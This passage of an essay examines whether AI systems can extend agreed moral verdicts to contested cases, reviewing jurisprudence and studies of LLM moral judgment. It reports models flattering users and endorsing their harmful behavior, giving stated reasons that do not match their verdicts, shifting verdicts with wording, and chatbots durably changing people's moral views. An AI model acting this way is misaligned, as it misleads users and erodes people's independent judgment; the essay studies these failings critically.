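Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether comparing cases carefully can yield a new verdict from old ones without any theory. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) sets out the dispute between Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein and applies it to AI.

Dworkin thought that a judge should decide a hard case in two steps. She first lists principles that could explain the earlier decisions, and discards any that don't fit most of the important decisions or that express no idea of justice. If several principles remain, she chooses the one that shows the whole legal record in its best moral light. Dworkin accepts that precedents alone do not settle a hard case, and he wants the judge to settle it by moral argument. On his account, a system that extends a library of agreed verdicts to a contested case has made a moral choice, whether or not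 anyone wrote the principle down.

An example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart shows why it is hard to learn from cases alone. A father teaches his son how to behave in church by taking off his own hat. The boy cannot tell which parts of the action to copy. Caputo notes that people disagree about whether piety requires covering or uncovering the head for prayer. A boy who had learned only "hats off" would offend people in a synagogue. If he had understood that the point was to show respect, he might have asked how people there show it.

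Sunstein raises an objection to his own position on reasoning by analogy, which is that any two things are alike in infinitely many ways, so a comparison is useless without some idea of which likenesses matter, and the cases cannot supply that idea. One of his answers is that general principles have the same weakness, but worse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the compulsory sterilization of a woman by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein thinks Holmes went wrong by reasoning from a very general principle without testing it against other cases, which would have constrained him.

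His other answer is that firm judgments about particular cases deserve priority over theories. As lawyers make these judgments consistent with each other, they arrive at modest principles that indicate which likenesses matter. One such principle might be that websites should treat children differently from adults, which people can accept without agreeing why. According to Caputo, Sunstein later conceded that this doesn't fully solve the problem and that analogy needs some theory.

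This concession brings the two positions closer, and the remaining question is how far the modest principles reach. If all the parties accept "treat children differently" and the new case depends on a user's age, a system can extend the library without favoring any of them. For the distant famine, the modest principle would have to be something like "distance does not matter", which the parties dispute.

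Caputo applies the objection to the University of Washington's case repositories, where legal experts choose the dimensions along which cases vary. He argues that this limits the possible comparisons to those the experts consider important, which reduces pluralism. (He has since begun working with the team.) He would rather have a language model generate varied cases and show them to people who start from different principles. Wherever they choose the same outcome, the builders would record an incompletely theorized agreement. This would make a better library, but people would still have to judge each case, so it wouldn't reduce the shortage of judges.

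### The particularist reply

Some philosophers, called particularists, deny that moral judgment needs any principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, gives rules little role even for single features of a case. For example, having promised to do something usually counts in favor of doing it, but perhaps not if someone forced you to promise. On this view, a good judge sees how the features of each case work together, without applying a formula. Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how this is possible, since they sort cases without anyone giving them rules.

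If he is right, a model trained on verdicts need not contain a theory. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, doubts this, partly on the basis of small neural networks that classify moral cases. People judge cases to be more or less alike in several respects at once. He thinks that when they put those respects into words, they state standards about what counts for or against an act, and that these standards are "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough for a person to reason with consciously. He doesn't think people need a complete standard that settles every case, but he agrees that there must be some general limits on relevance. Without them, any two people would be alike in endlessly many ways, such as not being identical to one fish or to two fish.

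A neural network may still follow a standard that nobody could survey. Guarini imagines a principle as long as a thousand encyclopedia volumes, and calculates that 200 million lines of computer code would fill about that many. Printed one per line, Delphi's 11 billion weights would fill about 55,000 volumes. Nobody who contributed a verdict could have read such a standard, let alone agreed to it.

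The dispute between particularists and their critics matters less to the parties to an agreement than it seems to, though, because the contested-case argument is only about verdicts, not principles. Even a wise particularist who answers every contested case contradicts one party each time.

### Whose values the examples carry

Delphi's developers trained it on people's judgments to avoid imposing their own values. *Can machines learn morality?* claims that this works if there are many carefully curated examples.

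The claim is partly right. Many of Delphi's verdicts were not its developers' opinions, and the developers worked hard to try to correct some of them. But the two conditions are not enough to support the argument. A large number of examples makes a model better at similar cases, but it cannot settle a contested case unless the examples include contested cases, along with somebody's answers to them. Careful curation means that researchers decide which examples to include. The values in Delphi came from the crowdworkers, the web text and the people who selected both, and Fraser and colleagues needed several questionnaires to find out roughly what those values were.

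News reports said that an early version of Delphi, when asked about abortion, answered "It's murder". Version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In between, the developers had updated the system to stop it producing racist and sexist judgments, though it isn't clear whether that caused the change. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59 percent of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent said it should be illegal in all or most, so each version contradicted tens of millions of people. The developers did not have to write down a position on abortion for Delphi to give either answer.

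Like Talat and colleagues, *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* raises the concern that learning from common opinion alone would preserve its errors. Its own approach is to train on named theories, so the researchers plainly have to choose which theories to include and how to combine them. This imposes more than Delphi's developers wanted to. But anyone who dislikes the weight given to killing can at least find the number and ask for a different one.

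## Whether the verdicts are stable and the stated reasons sound

A casuist has to give similar cases the same verdict and, when two verdicts differ, name the feature that makes the difference. Critics have long doubted that casuists do this honestly. In his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of excusing almost anything. Some taught that a wrong act became permissible if the person directed their intention at something innocent. For example, a gentleman could not accept a duel, but he could walk in the field where his challenger was waiting and defend himself if attacked. Some also taught that a person could follow one respected theologian's opinion even if most theologians disagreed, so a penitent who disliked one priest's verdict could look for a more lenient priest.

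Jonsen and Toulmin answer that Pascal exposed abuses of casuistry but did not discredit the method. His criticism would apply to an AI system if its verdicts depended on how people phrased a question or on who was asking. A user who disliked a verdict could reword the question until the answer changed, and each answer would come with a fluent justification. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, because developers usually test each case once, in one wording.

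### The same quarrel in different words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much wording affects models' moral judgments. It uses 2,939 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", all from early 2025 to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to preserve the underlying conflict. Three were small edits, such as adding a sentence about the warm weather. Two changed the viewpoint, either by removing the forum's jargon or by retelling the story in the third person. The other six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

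Four other models judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. The table shows how often, in percent, each kind of change altered the verdict. The first column gives the share of posts on which three runs with the same text did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Same text, three runs | Small edits | Changed viewpoint | Added remark |
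|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |

The small edits probably had a slight effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard them as harmless because they changed verdicts about as often as the models' verdicts varied between repeated runs. The first column overstates how often a single repeat would change the verdict, because it includes a post if any of its three runs differed.

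Changing the viewpoint clearly had a larger effect, though some of that effect may be reasonable. A careful reader might trust a neutral narrator more than someone telling their own side of a quarrel. The forum's jargon may also lead a model to treat the post as a kind of story in which the poster is usually in the right. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all kept the central conflict. But the study didn't collect human verdicts on the rewritten posts, so it can't show whether those verdicts would have stayed the same.

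Verdicts changed most often where the models had originally blamed no one. The paper gives two different rates for these posts, 30 and 54 percent, against 9 percent for posts where the models had blamed the other party. Rewriting a post also changed the verdict more often when a model's repeated answers to that post varied. Builders could therefore ask a model several times and return the case to people if its answers vary. However, this would miss many unstable verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer three times on 96 percent of posts, yet a change of viewpoint altered its verdict 17 percent of the time.

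The format of the question also affected the verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23 percent of the verdicts, and so did moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put their standing instructions. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers chose the 100 posts to contain equal numbers of four verdicts, which over-represents the less stable ones. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19 percent of their verdicts across formats.

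Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, report that models' moral judgments changed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about those judgments do not hold up, which is a reason for caution about any measurement of which moral theory a model leans toward.

### Who is asking

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the models the posts with no instructions, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot. The share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38 percent to 9 percent, and 21 percent of answers gave no verdict. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Another model sorted these free-form answers into the five verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66 percent of the time. But they agreed 89 percent of the time on whether an answer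 blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is probably real.

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and others compared models' responses with people's (Stanford, 2026). On general requests for advice and posts from Reddit, the models endorsed the user's position 49 percent more often than people did. When users described harmful behavior, the models endorsed it 47 percent of the time. In earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, cited by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models were given each side's account of the same forum quarrels and affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. This is very close to what Pascal described, since each party can consult the same adviser and come away excused.

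Flattery does not explain every change in verdict. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, remarks of this kind slightly increased blame for the narrator. A remark that other people had criticized the narrator increased it more, by 4.3 percentage points. A reasonable judge might treat other people's opinions as evidence, but the man's confidence in himself is almost no evidence of what happened.

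Verdicts can also depend on who appears in the case. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on four dilemmas in 50,400 trials, varying protected attributes such as race and sex. Every model showed significant biases, and the favored groups differed by model and dilemma. A casuist who decided cases this way would have to defend race or sex as a factor, which few parties to an agreement would accept.

### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

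*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on the same dilemmas. The models came from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families, which are now old. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing. People also show this preference, called omission bias, but less strongly.

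A second study found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question, another bias that people did not share. Suppose someone has discovered that a colleague is stealing and asks a model for advice. The two biases favor the same answer to the first question below and opposite answers to the second.

| Question | Model that prefers inaction | Model that prefers "no" |
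|---|---|---|
| Should I report my colleague? | No (stay silent) | No (stay silent) |
| Should I stay silent about my colleague? | Yes (stay silent) | No (report) |

A preference for inaction is not clearly a mistake. Many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, though a utilitarian would call the models' preference a bias toward deontology. But no moral theory makes the right choice depend on which of these two questions someone asks. A person could get permission to stay silent by asking the first question, or encouragement to report by asking the second.

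Cheung and colleagues repeated the test with everyday dilemmas adapted from forum posts. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models again showed both biases, and the people showed neither. The researchers also found evidence that the biases come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text model into a chatbot. If so, they are side effects that different fine-tuning might remove.

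### Whether the reasons match the choices

A stable verdict can still come with a bad reason. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man named Heinz considers stealing a drug that his dying wife needs but he cannot afford. AI judges sorted the answers into the six stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed. The first two stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle two concern social expectations and rules, and the last two concern abstract principles.

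The models' answers fell into the top two stages 86 percent of the time. Kasat and colleagues put the share for human adults at about 20 percent, with about half at stage four. They also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of lower stages. The gap between reasons and choices was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models with extra training in reasoning. Across all the models, reasons and choices were still fairly closely related, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

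Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. The high-stage language is well documented, but the evidence that the models' choices don't match it is weaker. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage may decide that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so it isn't clear what would make a choice lower-stage. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring may be circular, because the top stages resemble what developers reward in training. No people checked the AI judges' scores.

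*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example of reasoning that does not match the answer. It contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas and descriptions of characters who weigh the considerations differently. Fourteen models had to say whether each character would find a certain action acceptable. When the character gave both sides equal weight, the correct answer was "ambiguous". GPT-5 got 24 percent of these cases right, worse than guessing among the three possible answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 51 percent. When the character leaned one way, GPT-5 got 95 percent right.

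In one case, an employee must take money from a customer's account without consent or a colleague will lose her job. Qwen3-32B's written reasoning set out both sides, each with a "maybe", then answered "no". The models were predicting a character's view, not giving their own. But if a model behaves like this when it judges for itself, a system that reads only its final answers will miss the conflict and won't return the case to people. The reasoning might be a better guide than the verdict to when a system should abstain, if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Kasat and colleagues cite research that found it often does not, including for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

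### Grading the reasoning

Most tests of models' moral abilities check only the verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, AAAI 2026) surveyed 69 such studies published since 2020. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared them with some standard answer. Only 28 checked consistency, 27 graded the quality of the reasoning, and 3 tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None tested whether the model's stated reasons had produced its verdicts.

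Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no standard answer to compare with. They would instead test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable judge gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases consistently and makes understandable mistakes. People with different moral theories look for much the same qualities in each other when they have to cooperate. Someone would still have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and that decision would be controversial in the cases where it mattered most.

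The panel that judged professionals shows how a test of stated reasons could work. Suppose a model's verdict is that a professional must tell the client, and its stated reason is that the client's reliance is enough to outweigh the loss of the job. Its verdict should then be the same when the client relies on the professional but a mistake would do little harm. If the model allows silence in that case, the stated reason did not settle the first one. Removing the reliance and checking whether the verdict changes would be a weaker test, because the serious harm from a mistake might be enough by itself to require telling.

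Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, graded five steps of moral reasoning: picking out the relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what information is missing. About 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published scenarios, some from Moral Stories, one of the Norm Bank's sources. Six models did at least as well as members of the public on every step.

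The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. The effects were modest in both experiments. The estimates imply that graders would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to the public's 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, and Claude's 41 percent of the time in the second. The models may have done worse in the second experiment either because they had not seen the scenarios before or because they had trouble with the irrelevant details.

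A model judging "breaking a neighbor's window" should first ask why the person broke it. Snoswell and colleagues name ClarifyDelphi, a later project that trained a model to ask such questions, as the clearest attempt to test this. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the public at noticing missing information but worse at picking out the relevant features already in the case. A model might therefore ask good questions but miss relevant details in the answers.

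*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. It recommends adversarial tests as well as confirmatory ones, since a model can imitate reasoning. UAB, a co-author's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision that models should not make until there is evidence of their competence. A long reflection would also require moral competence, since it would keep producing unfamiliar cases.

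### How human judges compare

Human judges are inconsistent too, and on some tests models do as well as people or better. *Scientific American* describes a study that compared GPT-4's advice on new dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Students, ethics experts and 100 online evaluators saw no significant difference in the value of the advice. Kilov and colleagues also included professional philosophers in their second experiment, and graders did not rate them higher than the public on any of the five steps. In both of their experiments, the researchers compared the models with the best of several human answers to each scenario, which is a harder test than a comparison with the average person.

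Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that the best current models probably reason about morality better than the median human. That may be true, and newer models may be more consistent than those tested by Cheung, van Nuenen, Lee, Kilov and their colleagues, or the 13 in Kasat's study, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. But the people who compared Appiah with GPT-4 rated the quality of single pieces of advice, which is little evidence of whether either would give the same advice if the question were worded differently. Cheung and colleagues tested this directly and found that people were more consistent than most of the models.

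Machines do have one advantage over people, because builders can question them repeatedly without the first answer influencing the second. A person who has just said "no" to reporting a colleague will remember it when asked about staying silent. A system could put both questions to a model in separate conversations and return the case to people whenever the answers conflict. This would catch the preference for "no" but not the preference for inaction, which gives the same verdict both times.

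## What happens when machine verdicts become precedents

A model's answers in separate conversations are independent of each other, but that changes if the builders add the system's own verdicts to the case library. Those verdicts become precedents, and the system compares later cases with them, as courts do with their past decisions. Other institutions have reasons to work this way too. Human verdicts are scarce, and once a hospital has acted on a machine's verdict, the next patient in a similar position will expect the same treatment.

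A machine verdict adds no new human judgment to the library. The system derived it from verdicts people had already given, using its own measure of which cases are alike. If the a fortiori constraint required the verdict, storing it does no harm, because the original precedent already settled everything the new one settles. Storing any other machine verdict extends the library beyond what people agreed to.

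### Nine cases on a line

Suppose a library of precedents covers how employers may monitor their staff, and every case is a point on a line from 0 to 1. At 0, an employer records when people log in, and everyone finds it acceptable. At 1, an employer hides cameras in people's homes, and everyone calls it wrong. Each new case takes the verdict of its nearest precedent.

Nine cases then arrive, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If they come in rising order and the system stores its verdicts, 0.1 is nearest to 0 and is permitted. The case at 0.2 is then nearest to 0.1, so it is permitted too. This continues up to 0.8, whose nearest precedent is 0.7, which the system has just permitted. If the cases come in falling order, the verdict at 1 spreads down to 0.2 in the same way.

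| Case | Rising order, with storage | Falling order, with storage | Any order, no storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | permitted | tie | permitted |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | permitted | wrong | permitted |
| 0.5 | permitted | wrong | tie |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | permitted | wrong | wrong |
| 0.9 | tie | wrong | wrong |

So the verdicts on seven of the nine cases depend entirely on the order in which the cases arrive. Each step looks reasonable, since 0.5 is much more like 0.4 than like 1. Smaller steps make the drift worse. If the cases are 0.01 apart and arrive in rising order, everything up to 0.98 is permitted.

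A steady rise is plausible, because an employer allowed one kind of monitoring may well ask for slightly more. But the order matters even when cases arrive at random. There is a gap between the highest permitted case and the lowest wrong one. Each new case that falls in the gap joins the nearer side, and the gap shrinks until only a dividing point remains. The probability that this point ends up below x is 3x² − 2x³. Its average is 0.5, but in 31 percent of possible histories it ends up below 0.25 or above 0.75. A case at 0.3, which the system would permit if it did not store its verdicts, ends up judged wrong in 22 percent of histories.

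With more than one feature, the border also becomes ragged. *Fractal properties of the frontier in Poissonian coloring* (Basdevant, Blanc and colleagues, 2023) studies the same process in a square and in higher dimensions. The process starts with one red point and one blue point. Further points fall at random, and each takes the color of the nearest earlier point. The two colors settle into random regions, and in the square the border between them has a dimension strictly between 1 (a smooth curve) and 2 (an area). A casuist must name the feature that makes the difference between two cases, but in a case library, a border like this would separate many nearly identical cases for which nobody could name that feature.

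Real systems would use more than one precedent. Case Law Grounding, for example, retrieves 15. That would slow the drift at first, but once the library held many machine verdicts, most of the precedents a system retrieved would be its own.

### Path dependence in the courts

A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the route taken to reach it. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway argues that the common law is explicitly path-dependent because the doctrine of stare decisis requires courts to follow earlier decisions. Each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form, much as permitting 0.4 leads to permitting 0.5.

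*Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect* (Stearns, 2013) describes a different mechanism, which requires judges who disagree. Suppose three judges must choose among a ban on monitoring (A), monitoring with consent (B) and free monitoring (C). The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the court compares A with B first, A wins, and then C beats A. Stare decisis stops the court from reconsidering B, although B would beat C. If the court starts with B and C, A wins in the end, and if it starts with A and C, B does. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, which Stearns calls path manipulation.

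He sees a partial defense in the rules on standing, which generally let people sue only over an injury of their own. Under these rules, the order of cases still affects the law but depends more on chance events than on litigants' plans, and he thinks this makes precedents more legitimate. Jonathan Siegel, one of his critics, replies that such rules only throw "a few grains of sand" into the workings of the courts.

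A machine library would have much less protection than a court against people who choose the order of cases to get the verdict they want. An employer who wanted permission for monitoring at 0.8 could submit seven milder cases first, perhaps in one afternoon, without waiting for anyone to suffer an injury. The builders could prevent this by shuffling incoming cases, but the dividing point would then depend on chance, which has no moral significance.

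### Advice that changes the judges

Machine verdicts can also enter a library indirectly. If people ask a system for moral advice and later serve as judges, they may repeat its verdicts, which would then be recorded as human ones.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report a test they ran about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed US residents one of these answers before asking them to judge one of two trolley dilemmas, the switch or the footbridge. The advice shifted judgments in both, and in the footbridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot rather than a "moral advisor" made almost no difference.

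Eighty percent of the participants said they would have given the same judgment without the advice. But their guesses about what they would have said leaned towards the advice almost as much as their actual answers did. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified their adviser and the advice, so the effect may have been smaller among people who read less carefully. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did, though some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were resistant to it.

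Newer experiments use real conversations and check whether the effect lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o instructed to reason as either a deontologist or a utilitarian, then judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time on their own. The researchers estimated each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, so one could rise without the other falling.

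People who talked with the deontological version became more deontological but no less utilitarian, and those who talked with the utilitarian version became more utilitarian but no less deontological. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. A second experiment found that such shifts carried over to opinions on social and political policies. The conversations were short, averaging two or three exchanges per dilemma. The main weakness of the first experiment is that all three rounds used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier conclusions.

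*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. For half of the cases, a chatbot then argued for a higher rating if the participant's was below 5 and a lower one if it was above 5. Low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 about two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Ratings barely moved for cases that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

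Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, part of the change could have occurred simply because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. The neutral cases, which averaged about 5.5, would not show this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the immediate and later ratings. Only 26 people had given any low ratings that the chatbot could push up.

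In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment on the switch dilemma after reading a model's counterarguments, and 37 percent did so on the footbridge dilemma.

A long reflection is supposed to encourage people to change their minds after hearing arguments, so these shifts are not bad in themselves. But in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, random assignment determined which arguments people heard, and the same person would probably have moved the other way in the other group. If a library's judges had all talked with the utilitarian version for a year, the library would record their verdicts as human ones, and nobody reading it could tell how much of their utilitarian lean came from the chatbot. Most of these experiments told the chatbot which side to take, but a system giving verdicts would not need that instruction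 to influence people. Krügel and colleagues used the answers ChatGPT gave without it, and those answers still shifted people's judgments.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again. They argue that this loop can produce lock-in, where some beliefs become dominant and the alternatives fade.

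In the mathematical model, one AI advises N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements. In each round, the AI combines everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with their own evidence. Nobody notices that the AI's view already contains their own, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. The AI gives each person's view a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself.

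Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.1. If each person holds one unit of confidence, the AI receives 100 × 0.1 = 10 units and returns 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit to each, the same amount they started with. If both weights are 0.2, recycled confidence quadruples with every round trip. If they are 0.05, only a quarter comes back each time, and the recycled confidence shrinks toward zero. The threshold is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on the true value below the threshold and has no chance of doing so above it.

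The threshold looks easy to exceed for an AI with millions of users, but whether it is depends on how the AI combines their views. If it treats a million similar opinions as a million independent pieces of evidence, even tiny weights exceed the threshold. If it averages them, so that the λ₁ weights sum to 1, the loop stays below the threshold as long as people trust the AI less than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people discount large groups, and that independent fact-checking works against lock-in. In their model, people never talk to each other and there is a true value to find, but moral questions may not have one that everyone would recognize. The worry for a long reflection is then that people's early views would outweigh anything they thought of later.

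They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarized the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one extreme. The simulation shows the loop working in ordinary language, but 101 copies of one model may agree more easily than people, and the agents' prompts specified how much to trust the authority.

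The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with GPT models through a public website over a year. They measured the range of concepts in people's messages, mainly those related to morality, politics or religion. The range shrank over time for GPT-4 but grew for GPT-3.5. It turned downwards at each of the three switches to a newer model version that they could study. When they followed the most active individual users, the switches reduced diversity on all six of their measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

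The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occur. The measure also reflects what people write about more than what they believe, so someone who asks about fewer moral topics may not have changed any verdict.

### One model in many institutions

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* points out that people send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day and that 1.3 million developers in the US have built products on OpenAI's technology. Any moral leaning ChatGPT has could therefore affect society as a whole. Institutions that use different products may be consulting the same model.

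In the line example, suppose 100 employers each keep their own library, starting from the same two human verdicts, and their cases arrive in separate random orders. Eventually about 22 of the libraries would class a case at 0.3 as wrong and 78 would class it as permitted. Staff would have reason to complain that their rights depended on where they worked. But the disagreement would show that the agreed verdicts had not settled the case, and people could then consider it. With one shared library, there is a 22 percent chance that the case is classed as wrong everywhere, and no disagreement would show that it could have gone the other way.

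Separate libraries would help less if they all used the same model to judge which cases are alike, because they would all share its errors. The threshold in Qiu and colleagues' model is another reason to keep libraries separate. An AI that advises a committee of 11 reaches the threshold only when both weights are about 0.3, while one that advises 10,000 people reaches it when both are 0.01. Qiu and colleagues are less optimistic about giving each person a personal AI, which they think would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

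### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to store only human verdicts. In the line example, the dividing point then stays at 0.5 whatever order the cases come in. The system would still treat identical cases alike if it always compared them in the same way, because the library would not change between them. However, the library would grow only as fast as human panels could judge new cases.

*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a court system that extends rulings to new cases, much as an AI casuist would extend agreed verdicts. A higher court can work out the right outcome of any case it hears, but it can't hear them all. Lower courts compare each new case with the nearest higher-court rulings on either side, and their own decisions never become precedents. Even so, the law is path-dependent, because what the higher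 court learns from one case affects which case it chooses next. Eventually no other case is worth hearing, and the higher court stops with many questions still open.

In that model, though, the order of cases cannot corrupt the higher court's own rulings, because the court always sees the right outcome. A human panel may not. If its members have taken advice from the system, the system's verdicts can still influence its later ones through the panel, even if only the panel's verdicts are stored.

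Letting precedents expire can make drift worse. Suppose every precedent, including the original human verdicts, lapses after three further cases. When 0.9 arrives in rising order, the library contains only 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, all permitted, so the system permits 0.9. It would also permit hidden cameras at home if asked about them again. Letting only the machine's verdicts lapse one by one doesn't help either, because each case relies on the one before it. Deleting all of the machine's verdicts at once works better. If the builders do this after every three cases, the system permits 0.1 to 0.6 in rising order and 0.1 to 0.3 in falling order, so the order affects three cases instead of seven.

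A third option is to let people overrule precedents. Hathaway argues that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Machine verdicts have a weaker claim to protection than a court's, since no judge takes responsibility for them, although people may have made plans that rely on them. Overruling them one at a time is not enough. If a panel looks at the library after the rising order and rules that 0.5 is wrong, the system still permits the worse monitoring at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. To prevent this, the library has to record which precedent each verdict relied on. The builders could then delete the verdicts that depended on 0.5 and have the system decide those cases again, and it would judge all three wrong. A model trained on the verdicts, as Delphi was, keeps no such record.

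Overruling also requires someone to notice the problem. Panels could re-judge a random sample of the system's verdicts. Suppose they check 100 out of 10,000. If people would reject 5 percent of the verdicts, the sample will contain about five bad ones, and the chance of finding none is 0.6 percent. If people would reject just ten of the 10,000, the panels will miss them all about 90 percent of the time. Random checks therefore detect widespread drift well but often miss rare errors, which may be the most serious. Panels could also choose cases for what they would teach. In Callander and Clark's model, the best case for the higher court to hear is almost never the closest call or the one least like past cases.

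The panels would have to judge each case before seeing the system's verdict, because participants in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues couldn't discount advice once they had read it. Even then, panelists who had used the system for years might agree with it because it had influenced them. Qiu and colleagues call for randomized experiments with human subjects to test for such effects, and suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for some users. Builders could ask a random subset of panelists not to use the system for moral advice, then compare their verdicts with the others'. A growing gap would show that the system was changing the panelists' judgments, but not which group was judging better.

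## What such a system could do during a long reflection

How much a system influences the people who judge alongside it depends partly on its job. As a clerk, it could find the precedents for a new case and set them out so that people can decide the case. As a judge, it could issue verdicts that people act on. As a surveyor, it could report where the parties' theories give the same verdict and where they differ. One trained model could do any of these jobs, and the choice of job matters most when a case contains something that no precedent covers.

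### A companion that a patient depends on

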